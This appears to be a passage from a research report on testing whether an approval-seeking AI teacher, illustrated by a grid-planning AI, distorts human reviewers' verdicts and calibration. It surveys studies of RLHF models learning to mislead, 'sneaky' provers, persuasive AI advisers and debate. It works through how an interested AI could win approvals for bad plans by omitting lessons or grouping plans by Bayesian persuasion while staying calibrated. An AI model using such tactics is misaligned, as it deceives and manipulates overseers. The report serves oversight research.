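Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard, which would make the misleading answers an accident of ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and disagreed. They think bugs may explain a large part of the results.

The reward models for the reading task were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. They could not check quotations or reward an answer for being correct, so they could only reward an argument for sounding good.

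The model in training saw very little of the passage either, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the answer can still earn reward by guessing and inventing support for the guess. When the researchers repeated the original training with the general reward, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, favoring A in some runs and B in others.

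The programming task had milder problems. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

They then reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from roughly half to just over 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

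In a further run, the critics withheld the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing information therefore can't fully explain that pattern, and the newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too. The critics take this as a sign that the original result is fragile.

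Wen and colleagues replied that they used flawed rewards deliberately, to see what happens under imperfect supervision, and that they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also argued that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, but accepted that the largest AI companies probably have the resources to avoid it. The critics answer that the original paper mentions none of these choices.

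The reply is reasonable on the reward model, because busy reviewers do approve things they can't check. It is weaker on the passages, because nobody would deliberately train a model to answer questions about a text it can't see. The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does.

The human verdicts still stand. The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, the task-specific reward or the programming task. People approved more wrong answers from the trained models, and in two of the three setups their verdicts became clearly worse. The critics also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from users' feedback.

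The disputed design is in some ways closer to the grid case than the corrected one is. Engineers who lack a concept can't check a plan that depends on it, so a reward based on their approval has the same flaw as a reward model without access to the passage. The design's second flaw was that the model given shortened passages usually had no honest way to earn approval. The grid AI would have one, because it can work out whether its plan is good. Whether it used it would depend on how well the engineers could tell good plans from bad.

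Both experiments used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, that are now old. Later work has not settled how often ordinary training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* reports similar evidence from a marketplace assistant, but the newer models in the conspiracy experiments differed widely in how readily they misled people.

### Helpful and misleading solvers

If a reward for sounding right can make wrong answers harder to spot, a different reward might make them easier. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems. One model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learned to predict whether each solution was correct.

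The prover played two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the "sneaky" role it tried to write wrong ones that the verifier would accept. Let V be how much more convincing the verifier found a solution than the prover's average attempt at the same problem. If V was positive, the reward was:

helpful role: +V if the solution is right, −V if it is wrong

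sneaky role: −V if the solution is right, +V if it is wrong

Solutions that were no more convincing than average got −1 whatever their answer. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from every round to date, so it had to learn to reject the sneaky prover's latest wrong solutions. In the ideal outcome, every helpful solution is correct and the verifier accepts them all, but it accepts no wrong solution from any similar model. In this report's terms, the correct approval rate would be 100% and the false approval rate zero.

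The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, showing them equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training. For comparison, the researchers had trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as well as the untrained model's solutions, although the helpful prover solved far more problems than that model. It solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness.

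The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds. This part is much less certain. It comes from a ten-person pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The researchers also tried a reward closer to the grid AI's, in which the prover was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The solutions' accuracy eventually collapsed, and the researchers stopped each round once fewer than a fifth were right. Larger verifiers learned to resist this after a few rounds of retraining. People's accuracy did not change significantly between rounds, but that result comes from the same pilot.

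A sneaky prover could help the utility build its test set, because it can plant flaws that are harder to find than those an evaluator would think of. But in early rounds the two prover roles wrote in such different styles that a tiny classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. Engineers might notice the same differences in style and pass the test without understanding the plans. The utility could check for this by running a simple classifier on the wording and layout of its good and bad plans. If the classifier can tell them apart, the evaluators need to rewrite the plans.

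### Right and wrong advice in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had the same persuader argue for right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, who was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Human partners earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

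Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than among people working alone when Claude argued for the right answer, and 15.1 points lower when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5. Human persuaders had smaller effects, 7.8 points in each direction.

Following a partner's advice is a kind of approval, so the formulas for d′ and c apply. The table below includes people working alone, to show how often people would choose the right or wrong answer without advice.

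| Quiz takers | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first experiment | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0 |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |
| Alone, second experiment | 75.3% | 24.7% | 1.37 | 0 |
| With DeepSeek v3 | 83.6% | 42.2% | 1.18 | −0.39 |

On these figures, Claude's arguments made people much more willing to accept whatever it proposed, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. DeepSeek's arguments seem to have made people's judgment slightly worse. Someone who looked only at the questions where the advice was right would have concluded that both models were excellent tutors.

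The calculation is uncertain because two of the reported figures disagree. Liu and colleagues separately report that people followed Claude's right advice 88.6% of the time. With two options, this should equal the rate of correct answers, and it is not clear why it is higher. Using 88.6%, along with the 45.7% of the time that people followed wrong advice, would put d′ at about 1.3, a modest improvement. The threshold falls in both versions of the calculation.

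An adviser this persuasive can still be useful if it is right often enough. If people had responded the same way to more reliable versions of these models, Claude would have needed to argue for the right answer on about 55% of questions, and DeepSeek on about 68%, for people to be as accurate with the model's help as without it.

As the quiz went on, people also became less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, by about 1.6 points per question, but not significantly less likely to follow its right advice. A similar pattern appeared with DeepSeek but not with human persuaders. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. These analyses were exploratory, and people who catch an error may follow less advice simply because they know more. Still, the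 results suggest that showing engineers a few of the AI's bad plans during the course might protect them a little.

### One adviser, right half the time

Researchers on AI oversight call a similar arrangement consultancy. One AI adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time, and a judge questions it before deciding. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared consultancy with debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers. Both arrangements used difficult questions from the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used. Only the advisers had the text, but software marked which of their quotations were genuine.

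Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Language model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time under the same conditions. The models involved, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, date from 2023.

The 78% figure averages over right and wrong advice, so very different patterns could produce it. Judges who accepted 95% of right advice and 39% of wrong advice would score 78%, and so would judges who accepted 78% of right advice and 22% of wrong advice. An AI with bad plans could exploit the first group much more easily.

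Khan and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong advice when the judges were language models. They made the consultants more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. Consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from this than consultants arguing for right ones, so the judges' accuracy fell. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, and accuracy rose. If human judges respond the same way, a single teacher becomes more dangerous as it becomes more persuasive, unless someone with the same knowledge can rebut it.

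### The agent score difference

The agent score difference condenses such results into one number. It is the average score an AI earns when it argues for something right, minus the average score it earns when it argues for something wrong. If the AI scores 1 whenever the judge accepts its proposal and 0 otherwise, this is simply the gap between the two approval rates:

agent score difference = H − F

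When half the proposals are right, accuracy is ½ + ½(H − F), so we can calculate either accuracy or H − F from the other. The human judges were 78% accurate under consultancy, which gives an H − F of 0.56, and 88% accurate under debate, which gives 0.76. For the language models under consultancy, H − F was only 0.08. In the quiz, it was about 0.38 with Claude and 0.40 with human persuaders, a difference small enough to be chance.

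A positive difference gives an AI that can choose what to propose some incentive to propose good plans, because they get more approval than bad ones. If the difference is negative, bad plans get more approval. The task-specific training in Wen and colleagues' experiment seems to have made the difference negative. If about half of the answers were right, it fell from about 0.14 before training to −0.17 after it.

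A positive difference doesn't make an AI safe, because bad plans may still be approved often. If good plans are hard to find, an AI that gets 45% of its bad plans approved may do well by proposing many of them. Like accuracy, the difference can also change little when the threshold shifts. The biased course in the earlier example lowered it only from 0.20 to 0.18. The measure is useful for comparing ways of organising a review, but the utility also needs to see both approval rates.

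### Team accuracy or the ability to predict errors

All these measures concern the engineers' verdicts on the AI's proposals. The utility might prefer to measure how well the grid runs when the engineers and the AI work together, since it cares about that most. Researchers call this team accuracy, and it can miss real learning. For example, an engineer may learn to reject a bad plan but write a replacement that is no better, so the grid runs as badly as before.

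Something like this may explain a result from Mozannar and colleagues (2023), who taught people where an AI tends to fail so that they would rely on it less in those areas. The lessons did not improve team accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions answered with help from GPT-3.5. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with the same lessons and a different measure. Instead of answering the questions, their 20 participants only said whether they would use the AI for each one, and the researchers compared these choices with where the AI went wrong.

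Eighteen of the 20 did better after the lesson. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations, and very unlikely to be due to chance. The same lessons looked useless by the other measure.

The second result is less secure than it looks. Participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the lesson, and no untaught group answered them twice, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because in a pilot many people recruited online misunderstood the task or did not take it seriously. On questions that matched none of the taught descriptions, the score rose from 0% to 63%. The lesson may therefore have changed how readily people use the AI in general, as well as their knowledge of its weak spots. Reporting separate rates for questions the AI got right and wrong would help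 distinguish these effects.

On the grid, the measure is almost the same as the verdict. If the AI endorses every plan it proposes, predicting that the AI is wrong means predicting that the plan is bad. The utility should therefore judge the course by the engineers' verdicts and use team results to learn what happens after a rejection.

Stringham and colleagues also offer two measures for deciding which weaknesses are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a group of cases. The error ratio is the group's errors divided by its successes. Of the 200 past plans in the utility's records, 80 went badly, 70 of them in summer. Summer plans therefore have a coverage of 70/80, or 87.5%, and an error ratio of 70/30, or about 2.3. Spring plans have a coverage of 12.5% and an error ratio of 0.11. A single lesson about summer plans would warn the engineers about most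 of the failures. An AI optimizing for approval has a strong incentive to omit that lesson, so the utility should calculate these figures itself.

People can misapply even accurate lessons. In Stringham and colleagues' study, scores rose for ten kinds of question, stayed level for one and fell for four. They fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Participants had apparently matched these questions to descriptions that did not fit them. Engineers could similarly misapply a new concept, approving a plan because it resembles cases where the concept worked. The test set will reveal this error only if it includes enough plans that resemble those cases but fail.

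## Checking whether confidence matches accuracy

An approval counts the same in the test whether the engineer was almost certain or nearly undecided. On the grid, an engineer with doubts may run another simulation or ask a colleague before signing a plan. A course that makes engineers surer can therefore do harm by leading them to skip these checks, even if it changes none of their verdicts in the test. To detect this, the utility has to compare how sure the engineers are with how often they are right, before and after the course.

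### Asking for an honest probability

For every test plan, the engineer states the probability that it is good, from 0% to 100%, and then gives her verdict. Some studies instead ask people how confident they feel on a scale from 0 to 100. That scale is harder to use because someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time, so the meaning of a confidence of 20 is unclear. A probability also implies a verdict, since she should approve when it exceeds A / (A + R), the same standard that applies to the share of good plans among added approvals.

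People may exaggerate to look decisive, so the utility should make honesty pay. Let p be the probability she states, and let y be 1 if the plan is good and 0 if it is bad. The utility deducts (p − y)² from her bonus. If she privately believes that the chance is q, she can expect a deduction of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The engineer can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if she states what she believes. If she believes 60%, she expects to lose 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.30 by saying 85%. Deducting the plain distance between p and y would encourage her to exaggerate, because she would expect to lose 0.48 by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%.

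*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used the squared penalty to set each participant's chance of winning a $4 bonus. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) scored people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. That also rewards honesty, but it sets no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong. Such rules give people a reason to report what they believe, but they don't make those beliefs more accurate. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which scoring rules did not improve calibration.

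The engineers should also know what share of the test plans is good. Suppose 80% of the plans they see at work are good, but only half of those in the test are. An engineer who expects the same share in the test as at work will state probabilities that are too high, and the utility may wrongly blame the course.

### The calibration curve and the Brier score

To draw a calibration curve, evaluators sort the engineers' stated probabilities into bins, such as 60% to 70% and 70% to 80%. For each bin, they plot the share of plans that were good against the average stated probability. If the engineers are perfectly calibrated, 70% of the plans they put at 70% are good, and every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that fewer plans in that bin were good than the engineers predicted.

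The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |pₖ − gₖ|

Here nₖ of the N plans fall in bin k, pₖ is the average stated probability in that bin, and gₖ is the share of its plans that are good.

The Brier score is the average of the squared penalty, (p − y)², over all plans. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the standard way to split it into three parts, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

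Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − gₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (gₖ − g)²

uncertainty = g(1 − g)

The share of good plans in the whole test is g. Despite its name, reliability is an error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the share of good plans differs more between bins, which means the engineer's probabilities separate good plans from bad ones. Uncertainty depends only on g. The split into these three terms is exact when all the probabilities in a bin are the same.

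For example, the utility's 200 past plans succeeded 90% of the time in spring, 30% in summer and 60% overall. Before any course, an engineer knows only the overall figure and says 60% for every plan. A persuasive course makes her say 85% for every plan, whereas a course on the seasons would teach her to say 90% in spring and 30% in summer. For now, approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one count as equally bad, so she approves any plan she rates above 50%.

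| | Verdicts right | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| After the persuasive course | 60% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3025 |
| After the course on seasons | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

She approves all 200 plans both before and after the persuasive course, so her approval rates don't show its effect. Her Brier score does, because after the course it is worse than if she had said 50% every time. The engineer in the top row, who says 60% for every plan, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good plans from bad ones. A low ECE alone therefore doesn't rule out undue influence by a teacher with a stake in the verdicts.

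### Too high or too low

Now suppose that approving a bad plan is three times as bad as rejecting a good one, so the engineer should approve a plan only if confidence in it is above 75%. At 60% confidence, she rejects every plan, including 120 good ones, for 120 points of harm. At 85%, she approves every plan, including 80 bad ones, for 240 points.

A gloomy course might have left her saying 35% for every plan. She would be 25 points too low instead of 25 points too high, and her ECE and Brier score would be exactly the same as after the persuasive course. But she would reject everything, as she did before, and no bad plan would reach the grid. Evaluators therefore need the gap with its sign:

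average stated probability − share of good plans

This is +25 points after the persuasive course and −25 after the gloomy one.

The signed gap misses a different error. An engineer who says 95% for plans that look good and 5% for plans that look bad may be far too sure in both directions, and the two errors cancel out. Hegeman and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by fitting a line to the log-odds, where P is the real chance that goes with a stated probability p:

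ln(P / (1 − P)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Perfect calibration gives an α of 1 and a β of 0. If α is below 1, people's stated probabilities are too extreme. If β is below 0, their probabilities are too high across the whole range. A course that makes engineers overconfident in general would lower α, and one that makes every plan look better would lower β. If β falls further with an approval teacher than with a neutral one, the approval teacher's stake is the most likely reason.

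### Growing surer when wrong

A simpler check, which needs no curve, is whether stated probabilities rise for good plans and fall for bad ones, as they should after a useful lesson. The course on seasons raises the engineer's average from 60% to 75% for good plans and lowers it to 37.5% for bad ones. The persuasive course raises both by 25 points. Engineers may grow equally sure of right and wrong verdicts, or grow surer of their approvals than of their rejections. If their accuracy hasn't improved to match, the course has probably changed little except their confidence. The comparison with accuracy is essential because an engineer who said 60% but was right 85% of the time ought to become surer of all their verdicts.

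Several things can raise people's confidence without improving their judgment. Selected examples had this effect in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Smyth and colleagues (2024) found that longer AI explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims with the help of AI explanations or retrieved documents were on average more than 60% confident in their wrong judgments as well as their right ones.

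Persuasive writing doesn't always have this effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports no evidence that explanation style substantially changed calibration, which depended more on which of two datasets people were judging. Evaluators should therefore compare courses using the same plans or closely matched ones.

People can even be wrong more often when they are more confident. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports this pattern among people who tried to tell AI-written texts from human ones without feedback. At the highest level of confidence, they did worse than chance. Those who got feedback were right more often when they felt sure. A plausible but false rule would produce the pattern seen without feedback. Engineers who learned from the spring plans that switching off two lines is usually safe might be most confident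 about the summer plans that fail.

### Calibration with one adviser or two

Michael and colleagues measured calibration in debates, where two advisers argued opposing sides, and in consultancies, where there was only one adviser. As in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, only the advisers could read the text, which here was a science fiction story. The judges stated their probabilities after each round and decided when to stop. Some of the advisers were people, many of them from a university debating team, and the others were GPT-4.

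| | Sessions | Judges right | ECE of final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

The direction of the errors is more informative than these averages. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be too cautious in human debates and too sure in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were too sure in all four settings. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Judges were overconfident at every level in the human consultancies, which are probably the closest setting to the grid AI's course because a single skilled persuader controls the evidence.

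The comparison is rough because only 19 people took part, the researchers added the consultancies partway through, and the mix of participants differed between settings. There were so few verdicts in each bin that the researchers drew the curves from the probabilities stated in every round. On that basis, AI debates had the lowest ECE of any setting, but apparently in large part because the judges were often undecided and gave probabilities of 50% to 60%.

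### A single adviser on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues also recorded confidence beforehand in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), so their study shows how confidence changed. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions the participants questioned one GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, and in another 448 they questioned two advisers that disagreed with each other.

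Accuracy barely changed with the single adviser, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates. The final Brier score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 with the single adviser, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time.

Some people with mainstream views were wrong beforehand and still wrong afterwards. Their confidence rose by 20.0% with the single adviser, compared with 9.9% after a debate. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a single adviser tends to raise confidence whether or not people are right. The evidence is strongest in the mainstream group, and sceptical participants became slightly more accurate with one adviser. People in both settings were still overconfident at the end, most of all when they were more than 80% sure.

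The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy has persisted with more recent AI advisers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about science and technology with help from Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a drop that could easily be chance.

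Confidence also helped predict accuracy after debates. Among all the people who had read a debate, including those about to discuss it in a group, 61.3% were right. Among those whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right, but only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. The utility could similarly let confident approvals through and send the rest for a second review, but this would fail after the persuasive course, because a cut-off of 80% would let through all 200 plans, including the 80 bad ones.

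### The cautious AI that taught better calibration

Showing the utility's engineers honest probabilities from a well-calibrated AI may not keep them well calibrated. Hegeman and colleagues found such a failure when they asked 300 novices to look at images of white blood cells and state the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. The novices judged 100 images and saw the true answer after each. They judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, then took a test with no help or feedback.

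Everyone saw predictions from the same AI model, which was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were underconfident given that accuracy. Another saw probabilities recalibrated to match the model's accuracy, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for over 80% of the images. The last group saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

| What learners saw | AI's reliability | Learners' reliability, before → after | Learners' ECE, before → after |
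|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.036 | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.206 → 0.159 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.005 | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.208 → 0.216 |
| Labels only | – | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.214 → 0.215 |

Only the cautious version improved the learners' calibration. Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group, and the groups did not clearly differ in how much their accuracy or resolution improved. An exploratory analysis suggests that learners who saw the cautious version became less certain in general without learning which cells deserved more doubt. They were still overconfident afterwards. Based on their average α and β, when they stated a probability of 90%, the real chance was about 68% before they saw the AI and 76% afterwards.

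The teacher's calibration and the learner's are separate quantities. An AI that is right 94% of the time ought to be nearly certain, but a novice who is right 70% of the time should not copy its certainty. People tend to copy it anyway. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments drifted towards the AI's and stayed there after the AI was removed, which could worsen calibration for most users. The utility can't assume that engineers are well calibrated because their teacher is, so it has to test them without the AI.

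The cautious version probably helped because these learners began overconfident, so it might not help engineers who begin too cautious. The experiment also covered only one visual task in a single session. Hegeman and colleagues add that their result does not justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty. The grid AI might exploit the same tendency without misreporting anything, by stating its certainty prominently whenever it recommends approval and omitting it elsewhere.

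### Few plans in each bin

ECE is unreliable in small tests. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that random scatter makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated source, because distances from the diagonal can't be negative and so never cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated engineer judges 50 plans and spreads her answers evenly over ten bins, her ECE will average about 0.15. With 200 plans it will still average about 0.07. The human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues had 96 final verdicts, and a perfectly calibrated judge would also average about 0.07 if those were spread evenly over five bins. Some of the measured error of 0.17 is therefore likely to be noise, and the difference from 0.11 under debate is less certain than it looks.

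Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but plans rated too high and plans rated too low can then cancel out within a bin. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the best number of bins grows with the number of judgments. Hegeman and colleagues used five. Because people like round numbers, which often fall on the border between two bins, the team calculated each figure twice, first with border cases in the lower bin and then in the upper one, and averaged the results. The Brier score and the signed gap need no bins, so a utility with a small test should rely on those.

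Pooling the engineers' answers puts more answers in each bin but can hide that some engineers are too sure and others too cautious. It also adds less information than the number of answers suggests. If 100 engineers judge the same 40 plans, the utility has 4,000 probabilities but only 40 outcomes, so a few misleading plans can distort the whole calibration curve.

Learners may also be overconfident before anyone teaches them. In the blood-cell experiment, nearly half of the answers in the opening phase were at most 10% or at least 90%, although people were right only about 70% of the time. A utility that measured confidence only after the course would blame the teacher for overconfidence its engineers already had. It could also miss a persuasive course, because someone who already says 95% can't become much surer.

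Evaluators can allow for this by comparing changes between groups. Suppose the signed gap starts at 12 points in both groups, then rises to 20 among the approval teacher's engineers and falls to 5 among the neutral teacher's:

(20 − 12) − (5 − 12) = 15 points

The engineers taught by the approval teacher became only eight points more overoptimistic, but a neutral teacher would have made them seven points less overoptimistic.

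## Why good calibration does not rule out influence

Calibration checks catch engineers who hold false beliefs about how often plans succeed. But a teacher can also win extra approvals from engineers whose stated probabilities are all correct. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone with a stake in a decision can often sway a perfectly rational person who knows about that stake.

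"Bayesian Persuasion" by Kamenica and Gentzkow gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone. If he finds out the whole truth, she convicts 30%. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows he designed the investigation to maximize convictions.

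### Grouping good plans with bad ones

Suppose the grid AI proposes 100 plans, of which 30 are good. The engineers know that 30% are good, and they approve any plan they think is at least 50% likely to be good. A neutral teacher shows them how to recognise every good plan. The interested teacher gives them a coarser concept that fits all 30 good plans and 30 of the 70 bad ones. It tells them, truthfully, that half of the plans that fit the concept are good and that none of the others are.

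| Teacher | Plans approved | Verdicts right | Calibration error | Brier score | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Neutral | 30 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Interested | 60 | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

With the interested teacher, the engineers say 50% for 60 plans and 0% for the other 40, and both figures are exactly right. The squared penalty is 0.25 for each of the 60 plans and nothing for the rest:

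Brier score = 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15

resolution = 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.06

The engineers' average confidence is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as before the course. If a learner is rational and knows how the teacher chose the lesson, the beliefs the lesson might produce, weighted by how often it produces them, always average to the belief she started with. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so a teacher who can reveal any amount of the truth can produce any pattern of beliefs with that average.

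The AI profits because verdicts jump at 50% while confidence moves smoothly. An engineer whose confidence in a plan falls from 30% to 0% rejects it, as she would have anyway, so the fall costs the AI nothing. A rise from 30% to 50% wins an approval. The AI therefore puts no good plans in the rejected group, where they would be wasted, and makes the engineers no surer of the approved group than they need to be. The most it can achieve is:

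largest share approved = share of good plans / confidence needed to approve

Here that is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. If approving a bad plan were three times as bad as rejecting a good one, the engineers would need 75% confidence, and the AI could win only 40 approvals, ten of them for bad plans. Approving those ten would do as much harm as rejecting all 30 good plans. At either standard, the engineers gain nothing from the course, even though it taught them something.

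When more than half of the plans are good, untaught engineers already approve every plan, so an AI seeking approvals does best by teaching nothing. It would not teach the earlier engineer, who said 60% for every plan.

The formula also suggests that a stricter standard would be a defence. If the utility required 90% confidence even though both errors were equally bad, the AI could win at most 33 approvals, only three of them for bad plans. If the AI kept its old course, the engineers would reject every plan and be no worse off than before. But a stricter standard would also block plans that are worth approving even though nobody could be 90% sure about them.

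### Comparing the course with no course

In this example, engineers taught by the interested teacher look fine on nearly every measure when compared with untaught engineers. Their calibration is perfect, their Brier score is better, and the area under their ROC curve rises from 0.5 to 0.79. Half of the added approvals went to good plans, which just meets the 50% standard that applies when approving a bad plan is as harmful as rejecting a good one.

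The false approval rate rises from 0 to 43%, while the correct approval rate rises from 0 to 100%. The neutral teacher's engineers approve the same good plans and none of the bad ones, which shows that it is possible to tell the remaining bad plans from the good ones. Without that comparison, the utility could reasonably conclude that nobody can tell them apart.

A teacher with a stake in rejection would not reveal this, because untaught engineers reject everything and that teacher would also do best by teaching nothing. The groups taught by the two opposed teachers would differ by 60 approvals, which would expose the influence even though both groups would be right 70% of the time.

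The comparison works only if the neutral teacher knows the finer distinction and teaches it. If both teachers used the coarse concept, the two groups would give identical verdicts, and the utility would mistake the AI's choice of concept for the limit of what anyone can know. This weakness is serious when only the AI understands the subject, because the utility may have no independent way to confirm that its neutral teacher has taught everything useful.

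### How much a calibration requirement allows

Recent work studies how much a teacher can still gain when it is required to be calibrated. In these models the teacher states a probability for each case and the learner adopts it, so the learner's stated probabilities are as well calibrated as the teacher's.

*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that perfect calibration allows exactly the patterns of belief that Bayesian persuasion allows. A perfect calibration test would therefore not stop the grid AI from grouping its plans in the way that suits it best.

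They mainly study a looser requirement called decision calibration, under which predictions have to be right on average only among cases that lead to the same action. Suppose the AI says 60% for some plans and 80% for an equal number of others, when 70% of each group are good. These predictions fail ordinary calibration, but they pass decision calibration because the engineers approve both groups and the average prediction is right. Learners who follow such predictions have no "swap regret", meaning that they could not have done better by consistently replacing one action with another. But this guarantee does not account for what better information would have been worth. In the example with 100 plans, engineers who rejected everything that the interested teacher led them to approve would still be right 70% of the time, so following the teacher leaves them with no regret about how they used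 the information they got.

Tang and colleagues also show that the teacher does not need to know in advance how common each kind of case is. With a single learner and enough past data, it can do almost as well as a fully informed teacher restricted to the same class of predictions. The teacher's purpose can also be unselfish. In one of their examples, an electricity company uses forecasts of strain on the grid to encourage people to save power.

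Real tests also have to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out the teacher's best predictions when its expected calibration error may be as high as some limit, ε. Applied to the 100 plans, their solution gives, for limits up to 0.2:

plans approved = 60 + 200ε

verdicts right = 70 − 200ε

With a limit of 0.05 on calibration error, the AI gives 70 plans a 50% chance of being good, when only 43% of them are. The engineers approve all 70, including 40 bad ones, and their accuracy drops to 60%. With a limit of 0.2, they approve every plan. A utility might well tolerate a calibration error of 0.05, since chance alone can produce an error of about 0.07 in a test of 200 plans.

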